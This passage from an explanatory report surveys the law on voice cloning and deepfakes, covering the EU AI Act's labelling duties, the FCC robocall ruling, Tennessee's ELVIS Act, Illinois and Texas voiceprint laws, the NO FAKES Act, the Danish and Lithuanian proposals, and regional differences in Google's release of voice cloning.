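| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Permission of the person imitated, and the main purpose of the tool |
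| Illinois and Texas biometric laws | In force | Consent to collect a voiceprint |
| US NO FAKES Act | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Consent of the person imitated |
| Danish copyright amendment | Proposed in 2025 | Consent of the person imitated |
| Lithuanian Civil Code amendment | Proposed in 2026 | Consent of the person imitated |

#### European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to mark artificial audio so that software can recognise it, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although a law that entered into force on 27 July postponed other parts of the Act. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to ComplianceHub. Developers must mark the output of new systems from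 the day of release. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover these duties.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* adds that companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission completed on 10 June 2026.

EU lawmakers treated some sexual content much more strictly than cloned voices. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amended Act bans "nudification" tools and systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The transparency rules require labels for cloned voices but do not prohibit voice cloning.

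#### United States

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers who use them in robocalls therefore generally need prior consent from the person they call, even if the person whose voice they cloned has given permission.

State laws protect the owner of the voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers imitations of a person's voice as well as recordings. It can also make a developer liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices without permission. Illinois and Texas regulate the collection of voiceprints, which matters to services that compare a customer's voice with a consent recording. New York has a disclosure law for artificial performers, which Tech Jacks Solutions dates to June 2026.

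The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The bill would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised copy (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026).

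After the committee vote, the bill still needed a vote in the full Senate, and Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the House committee had not yet considered its version. Three Republican senators raised concerns about free speech, and a Democratic senator commented on the duties the bill places on online platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. It was unclear how the federal right would affect existing state laws.

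#### Denmark and Lithuania

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to extend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. A Lithuanian proposal would change the Civil Code to ban reproducing, publishing or using a person's voice without consent. The Lithuanian change would give victims a clearer legal claim, but CaraComp points out that it would not stop a criminal from making a call with a cloned voice.

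#### Differences between places

A developer that operates in several places may need different release conditions in each. Google, for example, withholds voice cloning from much of Europe, India, Illinois and Texas. Laws on biometric data may be the reason, at least in Illinois and Texas, where collecting a voiceprint without consent is illegal regardless of the recording's length. The EU's transparency rules are an unlikely reason, because they also apply to preset voices, which Google still offers in France. Actu Alt Plus notes that Google launched the feature less than two months after those rules took effect, but that nothing connects the two.
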